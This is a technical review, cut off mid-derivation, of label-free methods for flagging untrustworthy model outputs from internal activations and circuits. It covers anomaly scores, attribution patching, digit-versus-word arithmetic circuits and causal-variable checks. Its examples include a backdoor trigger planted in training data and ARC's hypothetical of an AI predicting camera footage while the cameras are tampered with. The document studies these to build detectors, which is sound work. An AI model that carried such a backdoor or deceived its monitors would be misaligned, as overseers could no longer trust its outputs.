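# Internal Mechanism Consistency as a Label-Free Warning of Untrustworthy Model Outputs

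## What the signal is and how it is tested

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate calculations, and two inputs can reach the same output through quite different calculations. Research on internal mechanism consistency investigates whether these calculations can show that an output deserves less trust. A program can read them while the model runs, so the warning could be *label-free*, meaning that it would not require knowing the correct answer.

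*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates the idea with an image classifier that gives two pictures the same label, "airplane". It labels the first correctly because the picture shows wings, and the second because it contains a small checkerboard pattern, which someone planted in the training data so that the pattern alone would trigger that label. The two pictures differ in their *internal route*, the pattern of internal computation by which the model turns an input into its output. A detector might hence catch the checkerboard picture by comparing its route with those of ordinary airplane pictures.

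The checkerboard is an example of a *backdoor*, behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Much of the evidence in this field comes from backdoors because, as Keenan and colleagues point out, researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason abnormally in natural settings. They can install a backdoor on demand, and they then know exactly which inputs carry the trigger. But we cannot tell from backdoor experiments alone whether a detector that catches planted triggers would also catch oddities that nobody planted.

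### The recipe

Most detectors follow the same five steps.

1. Choose a *trusted set*: inputs on which people believe the model works normally.
2. Run the model on the trusted set and record some measurement of its internal route each time.
3. Take the same measurement on a new input and compute an *anomaly score*, a number saying how far the new route departs from the trusted ones.
4. Set a threshold.
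5. If the score is below the threshold, let the model answer. Otherwise abstain, or escalate to a slower check or a person.

The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) fits this outline closely. Its trusted set is 200 clean examples. It measures how much the model's internal state changes from each layer to the next, after the model has read the whole prompt but before it writes anything. One distance formula turns each layer's change into a number, and another combines these numbers into a single score. The threshold is the score that 10% of the trusted examples exceed, so the intended *false positive rate*, the share of harmless or correct cases that a detector flags, is 10%. If an input scores above the threshold, the system returns a safe stock message. To set the threshold, Min and colleagues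 score each trusted example using a combining formula fitted without it, because an input that helped to define "typical" will look more typical than a new one would.

Escalation suits detectors that need different amounts of compute. Keenan and colleagues envisage a low-compute monitor with a low threshold that flags many cases and passes them to a more compute-intensive detector for confirmation.

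The trusted set has to contain inputs for which people trust the mechanism as well as the output, so correctly labelled airplane pictures are not enough if many of them carry the checkerboard. It also has to resemble the inputs the model will receive later. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) deliberately tested a harder case by taking trusted questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and test questions from the hardest quarter. The test questions were *out-of-distribution inputs*, which differ systematically from the inputs used to build or calibrate the detector. In such a setting, a detector can flag a question merely because it is difficult, even when nothing is wrong with the model's reasoning.

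### Measuring the route

Most of the models are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the result. Each part adds its output to the token's list. The numbers computed during this process are the model's *activations*. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token after each one. That makes about 131,000 numbers per token, not counting those computed inside the layers. A *latent-space detector* looks for unusual values directly in the activations.

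The route can also be described as a *circuit*, the subset of a model's units or connections that contributes most to its behaviour on a task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) uses a stricter definition: the smallest part of the network that is faithful to the model's behaviour, meaning that the behaviour stays the same when the experimenter disables everything outside the circuit. Experimenters can test faithfulness, but minimality is much harder to establish because, as *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes, proving that no smaller circuit would do requires testing every subset. A circuit of 26 attention heads has about 67 million subsets. A looser definition is more practical for monitoring. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) ranks the units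 by their contribution and calls the top 1% the circuit.

To measure a unit's contribution, de Varda and colleagues compare two related prompts, such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". They record the model's own answer to each and define a preference score $M$, which measures how strongly the model favours its plus-answer over its minus-answer. They scale $M$ to equal 1 on the plus prompt and 0 on the minus prompt. The direct method, *activation patching*, is to run the model on the minus prompt, replace one unit's activation with its value from the plus prompt, and see how far $M$ rises. A large rise means that the unit carries much of the difference between adding and subtracting. This method takes a lot of compute because the number of runs grows as $n$ times $k$ for $n$ inputs and $k$ components (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025).

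*Attribution patching* replaces all those runs with a gradient-based estimate. For unit $i$, with activation $a_i(x)$ on the plus prompt and $a_i(x')$ on the minus prompt,

$$\text{attrib}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}.$$

The bracket is how much the unit's activation differs between the prompts. The derivative, taken on the minus prompt, is how sensitive the preference is to a small change in that unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.9 on the plus prompt and 0.4 on the minus prompt, and the derivative is 0.02. Its attribution is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so swapping this one unit should move the preference about 1% of the way from minus to plus. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimate for every unit at once, but the estimate can be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that it matched activation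 patching only weakly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27.

Once a detector has its measurements, it needs a way to say how far a new input lies from the trusted set. The most common choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*. If $z$ is the list of measurements for the new input, $\mu$ the average over the trusted set and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together, then

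$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

With a single measurement, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With two or more, it also accounts for which combinations are normal. For example, a detector might record two activations that each average 0 on the trusted set, with a standard deviation of 1, and that tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Two new inputs that give (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the average. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) but 6.3 for (2, −2), because the activations normally move together and here they have opposite signs.

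A simplified version, the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, treats the measurements as unrelated. It would give 2.8 for both inputs and miss the unusual combination, but it needs far less data. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 200 examples are too few to estimate them reliably. Min and colleagues use the diagonal version within each layer and the full version, with a correction for the small sample, across the few dozen layer scores. Their method can therefore detect an unusual combination of layer scores, but it may miss an unusual combination of activations within one layer if each activation is ordinary by itself.

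### Three meanings of "consistency"

Studies in this area use "consistency" for three different comparisons, and a result about one does not apply to the others.

The method above measures how closely a model's processing of one input agrees with its processing of others. A detector for the checkerboard does this, and so does the arithmetic work of de Varda and colleagues, who test whether a model uses the same units for "forty-four plus twenty-two" as for "44 + 22". The baseline is how the model usually processes inputs it handles well, and the comparison doesn't require understanding what those units compute.

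Checking for agreement with a known task algorithm requires more understanding, because someone must first know a correct procedure and find it in the network. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A correct procedure checks the price against each bound and answers yes only if it passes both checks. Huang and colleagues locate the activations that carry such intermediate results when the model answers correctly, then check whether the model computes these results again on a new question.

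An answer can be scored without reference inputs by measuring how well the model's components agree within one forward pass, a single run of an input through the layers. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes each layer's feed-forward output with and without that layer's attention update to find how attention changed it. It then measures whether this change points in the same direction as the attention updates of up to four preceding layers, and reports that the alignment tends to be higher for correct responses. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) also examines the computation behind one answer, but it measures the smallest intervention on the activations that changes the output.

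This differs from asking a model the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. That method compares outputs, and Miao and colleagues observe that a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

The three comparisons are likely to fail in different cases. A detector that looks for agreement with other inputs will penalise a sound method that is new to it. A check against a known algorithm will also penalise any valid procedure that its designers did not think of. A check for alignment among components could instead miss a faulty method, since its definition allows a model's layers to be perfectly aligned while they work toward a checkerboard.

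### Two targets

Detectors also differ in what they are meant to catch. Some are meant to catch wrong answers, while others are built for *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means flagging outputs that a model produces for different reasons than on trusted inputs, even if the outputs look normal.

An error detector and a mechanistic anomaly detector can give opposite results on the same output. If a photograph of a real airplane has the checkerboard in its corner, the classifier's label "airplane" is correct, so an error detector should not flag it. A mechanistic anomaly detector should flag it if the model relied on the checkerboard. An ordinary arithmetic mistake is the reverse case, because the answer is wrong but the computation behind it may be normal.

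The idea of mechanistic anomaly detection comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an AI system that predicts what cameras will see in a vault that holds a diamond. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", ARC's name for the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The system may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. Comparing the prediction with the footage would reveal no error in either case.

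Johnston and colleagues built this separation into an experiment. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions another. They report results separately for questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer and questions where it doesn't. On the first set, a detector cannot succeed by spotting wrong answers, so any success must come from some other difference between the two kinds of prompt, which may be the use of the faulty rule or only the names.

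### Measuring success

The usual summary of a detector's performance is the *AUROC*, the chance that its score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold.

Anyone who puts a detector to work does need one. *Selective prediction* means letting a model answer only when a score passes a threshold, and abstain otherwise. Two numbers describe the outcome. *Coverage* is the share of inputs answered, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answered. In the notation of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, with $N$ questions, a set $\mathcal{A}$ of answered ones, and $e_i$ equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

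$$c = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{N}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} e_i .$$

Take ten invented answers in order of anomaly score, three of them wrong.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anomaly score | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

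Without abstention, the error rate is 30%. With the threshold at 2.0, the model gives the first eight answers, two of which are wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 25%. It withholds one of the seven correct answers, a false positive rate of 14%. With the threshold at 1.0, the model gives four answers, all correct, so coverage is 40% and selective risk is zero. But it withholds three of the seven correct answers, a false positive rate of 43%. Selective risk does not fall steadily between the two thresholds. Going from seven answers to five raises it from 14% to 20%, because answers 6 and 7 are both correct.

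Pairing each wrong answer with each correct one gives 21 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81.

A risk figure means little without its coverage. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. These accuracies don't show which model is more reliable, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair test compares models at the same coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, does this by reporting selective risk at coverages of 50, 70, 80 and 90%.

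AUROC can mislead because it depends on what counts as a positive case. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, scores detectors on how well they separate familiar inputs from out-of-distribution ones. Average AUROC was near chance, yet when the same detectors were used to choose which predictions to withhold, each typically did better than random selection. A detector can therefore be poor at recognising unusual inputs and still be somewhat useful against errors, and the reverse may also happen.

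Papers also differ in which class they count as positive. *ShiftGuard* uses wrong predictions, while Miao and colleagues use correct responses. Reversing both the score and the classes leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes what the false positive rate measures. For Miao and colleagues, it is the share of wrong responses accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct ones. In the ten-answer example, it was the share of correct answers that the detector held back.

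### Where labels come in

A method called "label-free" may use correct answers at some stages but not others. Researchers can use them when building a score, when tuning it or setting its threshold, and when evaluating it.

De Varda and colleagues build their score without correct answers. They compute the preference $M$ only from the model's own answers, and they need to know beforehand only which format the model handles well. Keenan and colleagues also use the model's own prediction in place of a label. The methods of Huang and colleagues need labels at this stage, in the form of a "verified set" of familiar examples marked as answered correctly or incorrectly.

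Labels are easiest to overlook when they are used for tuning. Miao and colleagues describe their method as training-free, and it scores a new response without a reference answer. But it combines several signals, and they chose the weights separately for each subject area, using a fifth of each benchmark's questions as development data. Within the internal part of the score, the weight on agreement among components ranged from 0.07 for reasoning questions to 0.96 for knowledge questions, so anyone applying the method to a new subject has to find new weights or hope that the old ones fit.

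An operator can set a threshold from the trusted set alone by choosing what share of trusted inputs to flag. Min and colleagues use 10%, and Keenan and colleagues suggest 5% as an example. This method requires no examples with known answers, but it limits only false alarms, not the number of missed errors. To target a particular error rate among the answers given, the operator does need examples with known answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tests such thresholds by measuring how closely the error rate on new data matches the target. The error rate can miss the target when conditions change. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a standard calibration method exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials once the mix of question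 groups shifted.

Evaluation always needs labels of some sort, either correct answers or knowledge of which inputs carried a trigger. This is not a flaw in a method, but using those labels to choose thresholds can make its results look better. On their image benchmark, Keenan and colleagues report each detector at the threshold that gave the best result, which treats the detectors equally but shows each at its best. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates systems that use two scores with a threshold on each. It takes the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk at every level of coverage and describes the outcome as an optimistic bound. An operator who has to fix the threshold beforehand should expect somewhat worse results.

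## Shared circuits in arithmetic with digits and with words

A language model that answers "44 + 22 =" correctly may fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". De Varda and colleagues used this weakness to test whether models are more often wrong when they take an unusual internal route. Problems in digits serve as the trusted set because models are good at them. If unusual routes do accompany wrong answers, a model should solve a problem in words more often when it relies on the units it uses for digits.

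The test has 2,000 addition and subtraction problems with two or three terms, half of which require carrying. Each problem appears in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The 13 models come from six families and have between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. They are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so every prompt includes one solved example in the same format.

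Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian, and every model followed this order. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in four larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Their accuracy fell by about 66–87% on average when the digits in arithmetic problems were written in other scripts, such as Thai or Tamil. The problem is therefore not limited to small base models, although this study tested numeral scripts rather than number words, and newer models have since replaced the four it used.

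### Finding the circuit without correct answers

De Varda and colleagues apply attribution patching to pairs such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =", which differ only in their signs. The standard procedure would use the correct answers, 66 and 22, to find the units that push the model towards 66. This works badly when the model is usually wrong, because it finds units that would favour the right answer instead of those that produced the model's actual answer.

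They therefore use the model's own answers. Suppose that a model answers "sixty-four" to the English plus prompt and "twenty-two" to the minus prompt. The method looks for the units behind the preference for "sixty-four" over "twenty-two", even though sixty-four is wrong. With $x$ and $x'$ for the original and flipped prompts, and $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ for the model's answers to them, the preference on reading a prompt $z$ is

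$$m(z) = \log P(\hat y \mid z) - \log P(\hat y' \mid z), \qquad M(z) = \frac{m(z)-m(x')}{m(x)-m(x')}.$$

The rescaling in the second formula makes it possible to average over problems and compare formats.

The units are the neurons in the feed-forward part of every layer, read at the last token of the prompt. De Varda and colleagues average each unit's attribution over the problems written in digits and call the top 1% of units the numeric circuit. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 units each, so its numeric circuit contains about 4,600 of 459,000 units.

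They then compute two quantities. *Overlap* compares whole formats. It is the Jaccard index of the top 1% for digits and the top 1% for, say, English: the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. *Loading* describes a single problem. It adds up the attributions that the units of the numeric circuit $S$ receive when the model reads the problem in words:

$$\text{loading} = \sum_{i \in S} \text{attrib}_i .$$

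If the circuit had only three units, with attributions of 0.05, 0.03 and −0.01 on the English prompt, the loading would be 0.07. A high loading means the units that matter most for digits also account for much of the model's preference when the problem is written in words, and an anomaly detector would treat a low loading as anomalous.

### How much the circuits have in common

| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with numeric circuit | Share of units in common | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models |
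| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% | 0.47 (not significant) |

The Jaccard index is lower than the fraction of units that two lists share. If two lists of equal length have an index of $J$, they share $2J/(1+J)$ of their units, so an index of 0.145 means they share about a quarter. Two random lists, each containing 1% of the model's units, would share about 1% of their entries, for an index of about 0.005. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter of each list is about 1,160 units, compared with about 46 expected by chance.

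Random lists are an easy baseline to beat because some units may matter for almost any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared addition with five other tasks, including school science questions and true-or-false logic, in five models. With a cut-off of 1% and a gradient-based method related to attribution patching, the addition circuits had between about 300 and 400 neurons, and on average they shared only one to three of these with another task's circuit. The comparison is loose because Li and Subramani kept only neurons that reached the top 1% on at least half of the individual examples, but an overlap of a quarter is still far more than unrelated tasks seem to share.

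Part of the mismatch between digits and words may come from the difficulty of identifying a circuit at all, since methods for finding circuits disagree a good deal even when the format stays the same. When Li and Subramani applied two attribution methods to the same model and task, the resulting neuron circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.16 on average, and 0.32 to 0.43 for addition, at a looser cut-off of 10%.

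The overlap could reflect a shared topic instead of a shared calculation, but a result from Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) suggests that circuits depend on what the model has to do with the numbers, not merely on the presence of numbers. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, they gave five models expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" and asked either for the result or for the expression spelled out in words. Calculating in digits and calculating in number words produced similar circuits, while spelling out the same expression produced a different one. Kisako and colleagues trace connections between larger components, not single neurons, so the sizes of the overlaps aren't comparable with those of de Varda and colleagues.

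The ordering of the formats is weak evidence that overlap predicts accuracy. Overlap falls from English to Spanish to Italian in every model, as accuracy does, but the amount of training text in each language could explain both. The correlations across models are also uncertain. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the English correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. This interval assumes the models are independent, even though four are versions of Qwen-3. Larger models may also be better at English arithmetic and have more overlap for some common reason. Comparing individual problems within one model and one format avoids these difficulties.

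### Predicting failure and predicting success

Earlier work, such as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, used circuits to predict how well a model does on whole groups of problems, while loading gives a prediction for each problem. Correct answers had significantly higher loading than wrong ones in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

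These are moderate correlations. De Varda and colleagues don't give AUROCs for loading, but we can roughly convert the correlations by assuming that loading follows a bell curve of the same width for correct and wrong answers. At the median English accuracy, a correlation of 0.38 would then correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73.

Accuracy was near zero at low loading. It was better at high loading, but the outcome was still uncertain, an asymmetry that the average does not show. De Varda and colleagues measured this uncertainty by the entropy of correctness, which is zero when all answers are right or all are wrong and highest when half are right. They found that this entropy rises with loading. Using the numeric circuit therefore seems nearly necessary for a correct answer, but it is not sufficient. For example, a model might engage the right units and still misread a number word.

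This would make low loading a good reason to withhold an answer in selective prediction, but an answer with high loading could still easily be wrong. For example, a model might get 18 of 100 Spanish problems right. If the 50 answers with the lowest loading were all wrong, withholding them would raise no false alarms. But 32 of the remaining 50 answers would still be wrong, so selective risk would fall only from 82% to 64%.

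Some of the asymmetry comes from how often the models fail. In Italian, a rule that rejected every answer would be right 93% of the time for the median model. If accuracy rises from near zero towards one half, the entropy of correctness must also rise, regardless of the predictor.

A further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B removes this problem. De Varda and colleagues generated 20,000 new problems and, for each format, drew a sample in which the model had answered exactly 80% correctly. Even with most answers right, loading on the numeric circuit correlated with correctness, at 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. They report only correlations for these samples, so low loading has been shown to mean near-certain failure only in formats where models usually fail.

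### Does the circuit make the difference?

Attribution patching estimates the effects that activation patching measures, and the estimates can be inaccurate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the two methods on three tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. For the five attention heads with the largest effects, the average error was between 20% and 53% of the range of true effects. They trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, which a linear estimate misses.

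De Varda and colleagues therefore ran activation patching itself on all 13 models, replacing every unit of the numeric circuit at once, and measured how much of the preference for the original answer came back. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the preference came back more strongly on problems that the model had solved, and the correlation was significant in 32. It was much weaker when they overwrote the same number of random units in each layer, so the approximation does not explain the main result.

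This experiment shows that the numeric circuit has more influence over the answer on problems that the model solves, but not that too little influence causes the model to fail. Testing that would require making the circuit work properly on a failed problem and seeing whether the answer improves.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, ran a similar test on three Llama-3 base models, with arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Using only prompts that the models answered correctly, they identified neurons that mattered in all three formats. Then they took problems that a model solved as code or as a word problem but failed as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this repaired over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed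 multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures mostly come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from using a different one. This seems to conflict with de Varda and colleagues, who write that arithmetic ability fails to carry over to a new format when the circuit does not carry over. However, a unit's attribution depends partly on how much its activation differs between the plus and minus prompts. If the right units receive a garbled version of the problem, their activations may hardly differ, and the loading will be low. So low loading can mean that the model used other units or that it used the same units badly. A warning system could use either, but someone repairing the model would need to know which it was.

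The repairs are also weaker evidence than they appear from the 97% figure. Naganna and colleagues copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and in Llama-3-8B a linear classifier could usually read the answer from the activations by layer 19. The copied activations may therefore have partly carried over the finished answer, which would repair the output without repairing the calculation.

### Circuits from problems the model cannot solve

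The numeric circuit is a useful reference only if the model solves the problems that define it. De Varda and colleagues split their balanced sample of digit problems for Llama-3.1-8B into the 1,600 the model had solved and the 400 it had not, and built a separate circuit from each group. Loading on the circuit from solved problems predicted correctness on problems written in words just as well as loading on the full circuit did. Loading on the circuit from unsolved problems had correlations with correctness of −0.05 in English, 0.11 in Spanish and 0.10 in Italian.

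De Varda and colleagues describe this second circuit as not predictive, but "much less predictive" would be more accurate, because a correlation of 0.10 across 2,000 problems is unlikely to be chance. Some of the drop could also come from group size, since an average over 400 problems is noisier than one over 1,600. A comparison with 400 problems in each group would have shown whether it did.

De Varda and colleagues built circuits from the balanced samples in each of the four formats, and every circuit predicted correctness in every format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. A circuit built from Italian problems, for example, worked on digits. But drawing a sample of Italian problems in which the model answers 80% correctly requires knowing the correct answers. Digits are the practical choice because the model gets most digit problems right without any selection.

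### Comparison with confidence and with trained probes

A model's output already contains some information about whether it will be wrong, and using that information takes less work than finding a circuit. De Varda and colleagues compared loading with four alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B. Two measure confidence: the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer, and the entropy of its prediction for the first token of the answer, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. The other two are *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict from the model's activations whether it will answer correctly.

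They put all five predictors into one regression and divided the explained variance among them, averaging over every order in which the predictors could enter. Loading made a significant contribution in all three formats. In English it accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness, about the same as entropy's 11.9%. Entropy accounted for much more than loading in the other two languages, with 20.4% against 5.3% in Spanish and 11.1% against 6.0% in Italian. Entropy is the better choice for an operator who can have only one of the two signals. It also needs no correct answers and comes from a forward pass that the model has to make anyway. Loading still adds some information beyond entropy, at least in this one model. Wider tests are needed to show whether internal signals add information beyond output confidence on more varied questions.

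Loading matched or exceeded both probes in every format, but the probes were at a disadvantage on problems in words because De Varda and colleagues had trained them on 2,000 problems in digits. On digits, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92. The comparison is fair for someone who has correct answers only for digits, and it shows that loading transfers to a new format at least as well as a probe does. It does not rule out that a probe trained on English problems with known answers would beat both. The probes also use only the activations at the end of the prompt, whereas calculating loading also requires the model's finished answer and its answer to the flipped problem.

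### What stands between loading and a working monitor

The most restrictive requirement is the paired prompt. Arithmetic has a natural one, because flipping the sign changes the answer and almost nothing else. De Varda and colleagues suggest extending the method to programming, with Python as the strong format and a rarer language such as OCaml as the weak one, or to questions in English and in languages with less training text. A request to write a program or explain a contract has no obvious equivalent of a flipped sign.

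Each check also takes more computation than an ordinary answer, because the model has to answer the flipped prompt too and attribution patching then needs a backward pass. The backward pass requires access to the model's weights and software that can compute gradients, which a system built only to generate answers may not have. An operator can run the check only after the model has produced its answer, so the operator could withhold the answer but would still have spent the computation to generate it.

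De Varda and colleagues do not score a problem if its two prompts split into different numbers of tokens, or if the model gives the same answer to both. They don't say how many problems this removes. A monitor would need a rule for both cases. The rule for the second is easy because 44 + 22 and 44 − 22 have different answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both has made at least one mistake. Excluding problems with identical answers may therefore remove some of the errors that are easiest to catch, and including them could make the whole system look better than it does in the published correlations.

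An operator would also have to choose a threshold, which de Varda and colleagues do not do. The usual label-free method, flagging whatever scores worse than 90% or 95% of the trusted set, would probably work badly here because the trusted problems are in digits. Even problems written in English share only a quarter of the numeric circuit, so a threshold that suits digits might reject most problems in words, including many the model answers correctly. Choosing a threshold for a target error rate in Spanish would require Spanish problems with known answers.

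Anyone who knows that a model is better with digits can convert the problem into digits. Reddy and colleagues found that accuracy on unfamiliar scripts improved most when the prompt included a table matching each digit to its familiar equivalent. For arithmetic, conversion is easier than computing a loading and more useful, since it can produce the right answer where a monitor would only withhold a wrong one. Loading would be more valuable where no such conversion exists, for example when a user needs a program in OCaml and a correct one in Python would not help.

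## Checking whether a model computes the variables a task needs

Loading on the numeric circuit measures how much a model relies on familiar units, but not what those units compute. Huang and colleagues instead check whether the model still carries out the steps of a known procedure when it gets a new question. If it doesn't, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Describing the task as a causal model

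Their price-range task is called PriceTag. A typical question is whether an item at 8 dollars costs between 5 and 12 dollars. A *high-level causal model* describes a procedure for the task as a few variables and the rules that connect them. For PriceTag, the two bound checks become the variables $L$ and $U$:

$$L = [\text{price} > \text{lower bound}], \qquad U = [\text{price} < \text{upper bound}], \qquad \text{answer} = L \wedge U .$$

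The description is causal because it also predicts the effect of changing a variable partway through the computation. If an item costs 3 dollars and the bounds are the same, $L$ is false and the answer is no. Forcing $L$ to be true should change the answer to yes, since $U$ is already true.

A model could also get the same answers by finding the midpoint of the two bounds and checking whether the price is close enough to it. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) compared four candidate procedures in Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, by swapping internal values between questions and counting how often the answer changed as each procedure predicted. The share was at least 85% for the two procedures that use bound checks, and Alpaca's accuracy on the task was also 85%. The share peaked at about 72% for the midpoint procedure and another that treats the bounds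 as a single interval, compared with a baseline of about 60% for swaps in random directions.

Huang and colleagues adopt the two-check procedure for their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also noticed that the model may answer no without checking $U$ if $L$ is false.

### Finding a variable in the activations

A variable such as $L$ need not sit in any one neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 or 1:

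$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8 .$$

The network answers "true" if $O$ is above zero. We can test a guess that $h_1$ stores $x_1$ by activation patching, here called an *interchange intervention*, which copies a value from one run (the source) into another (the base). If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), copying $x_1$ should make the answer true. Copying $h_1$ gives $O$ = 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays false. The guess was wrong because each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ by 20 degrees undoes the mixture, and copying the first rotated coordinate gives $O$ = 0.08, so the answer becomes true.

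*Distributed alignment search* learns such a rotation by gradient descent. If the columns of $R$ are the learned directions, each perpendicular to the others and of length 1, the intervention on a list of activations $h$ is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The matrix $RR^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the learned directions, so the intervention replaces the variable and leaves the rest of the base unchanged. Training adjusts $R$, but not the language model, to make the outputs after a swap match the predictions of the high-level causal model. The share of swaps whose outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

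Huang and colleagues train on 10,000 pairs of correctly answered questions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they find $L$ in layers 8–10 and $U$ in layers 11–12, at the whole-number part of the item's price.

The restriction to rotations matters because a successful match from an unrestricted search would give no information about the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, such a search could match any network to any algorithm.

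### Counterfactual simulation

Once they have located the variables, Huang and colleagues use them to score new questions. For $L$, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on the test question, and record its answer and the activations where $L$ is located.
2. Extract the part of these activations that lies along the directions for $L$.
3. Insert this part into a verified question, one that the model is known to answer correctly, and let the model finish its computation.
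4. Compare the output with the one that the high-level causal model predicts.
5. Repeat with other verified questions and average the results.

They then do the same for $U$. If the model answers yes to a test question about an item at £8 with bounds of £5 and £12, its answer implies that $L$ is true. The table shows invented results for two such questions. The activations represent $L$ clearly in question A but not in question B.

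| Verified question | Original answer | Expected answer with $L$ true | Probability of expected answer, A | Probability of expected answer, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is 7 between 10 and 15? | no | yes | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Is 6 between 3 and 9? | yes | yes | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Is 4 between 12 and 18? | no | yes | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Is 9 between 2 and 6? | no | no | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Average | | | 0.95 | 0.60 |

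For question B, the model gives the expected answer only when the insertion should leave the answer unchanged. The inserted activations have too little effect to change the answer from no to yes, so the score is low.

The average serves to remove the influence of whatever else is in a verified question. Let $V$ be the variable's representation in the test question, $B$ the rest of the activations, which Huang and colleagues call background variables, and $Y$ the expected output. Then

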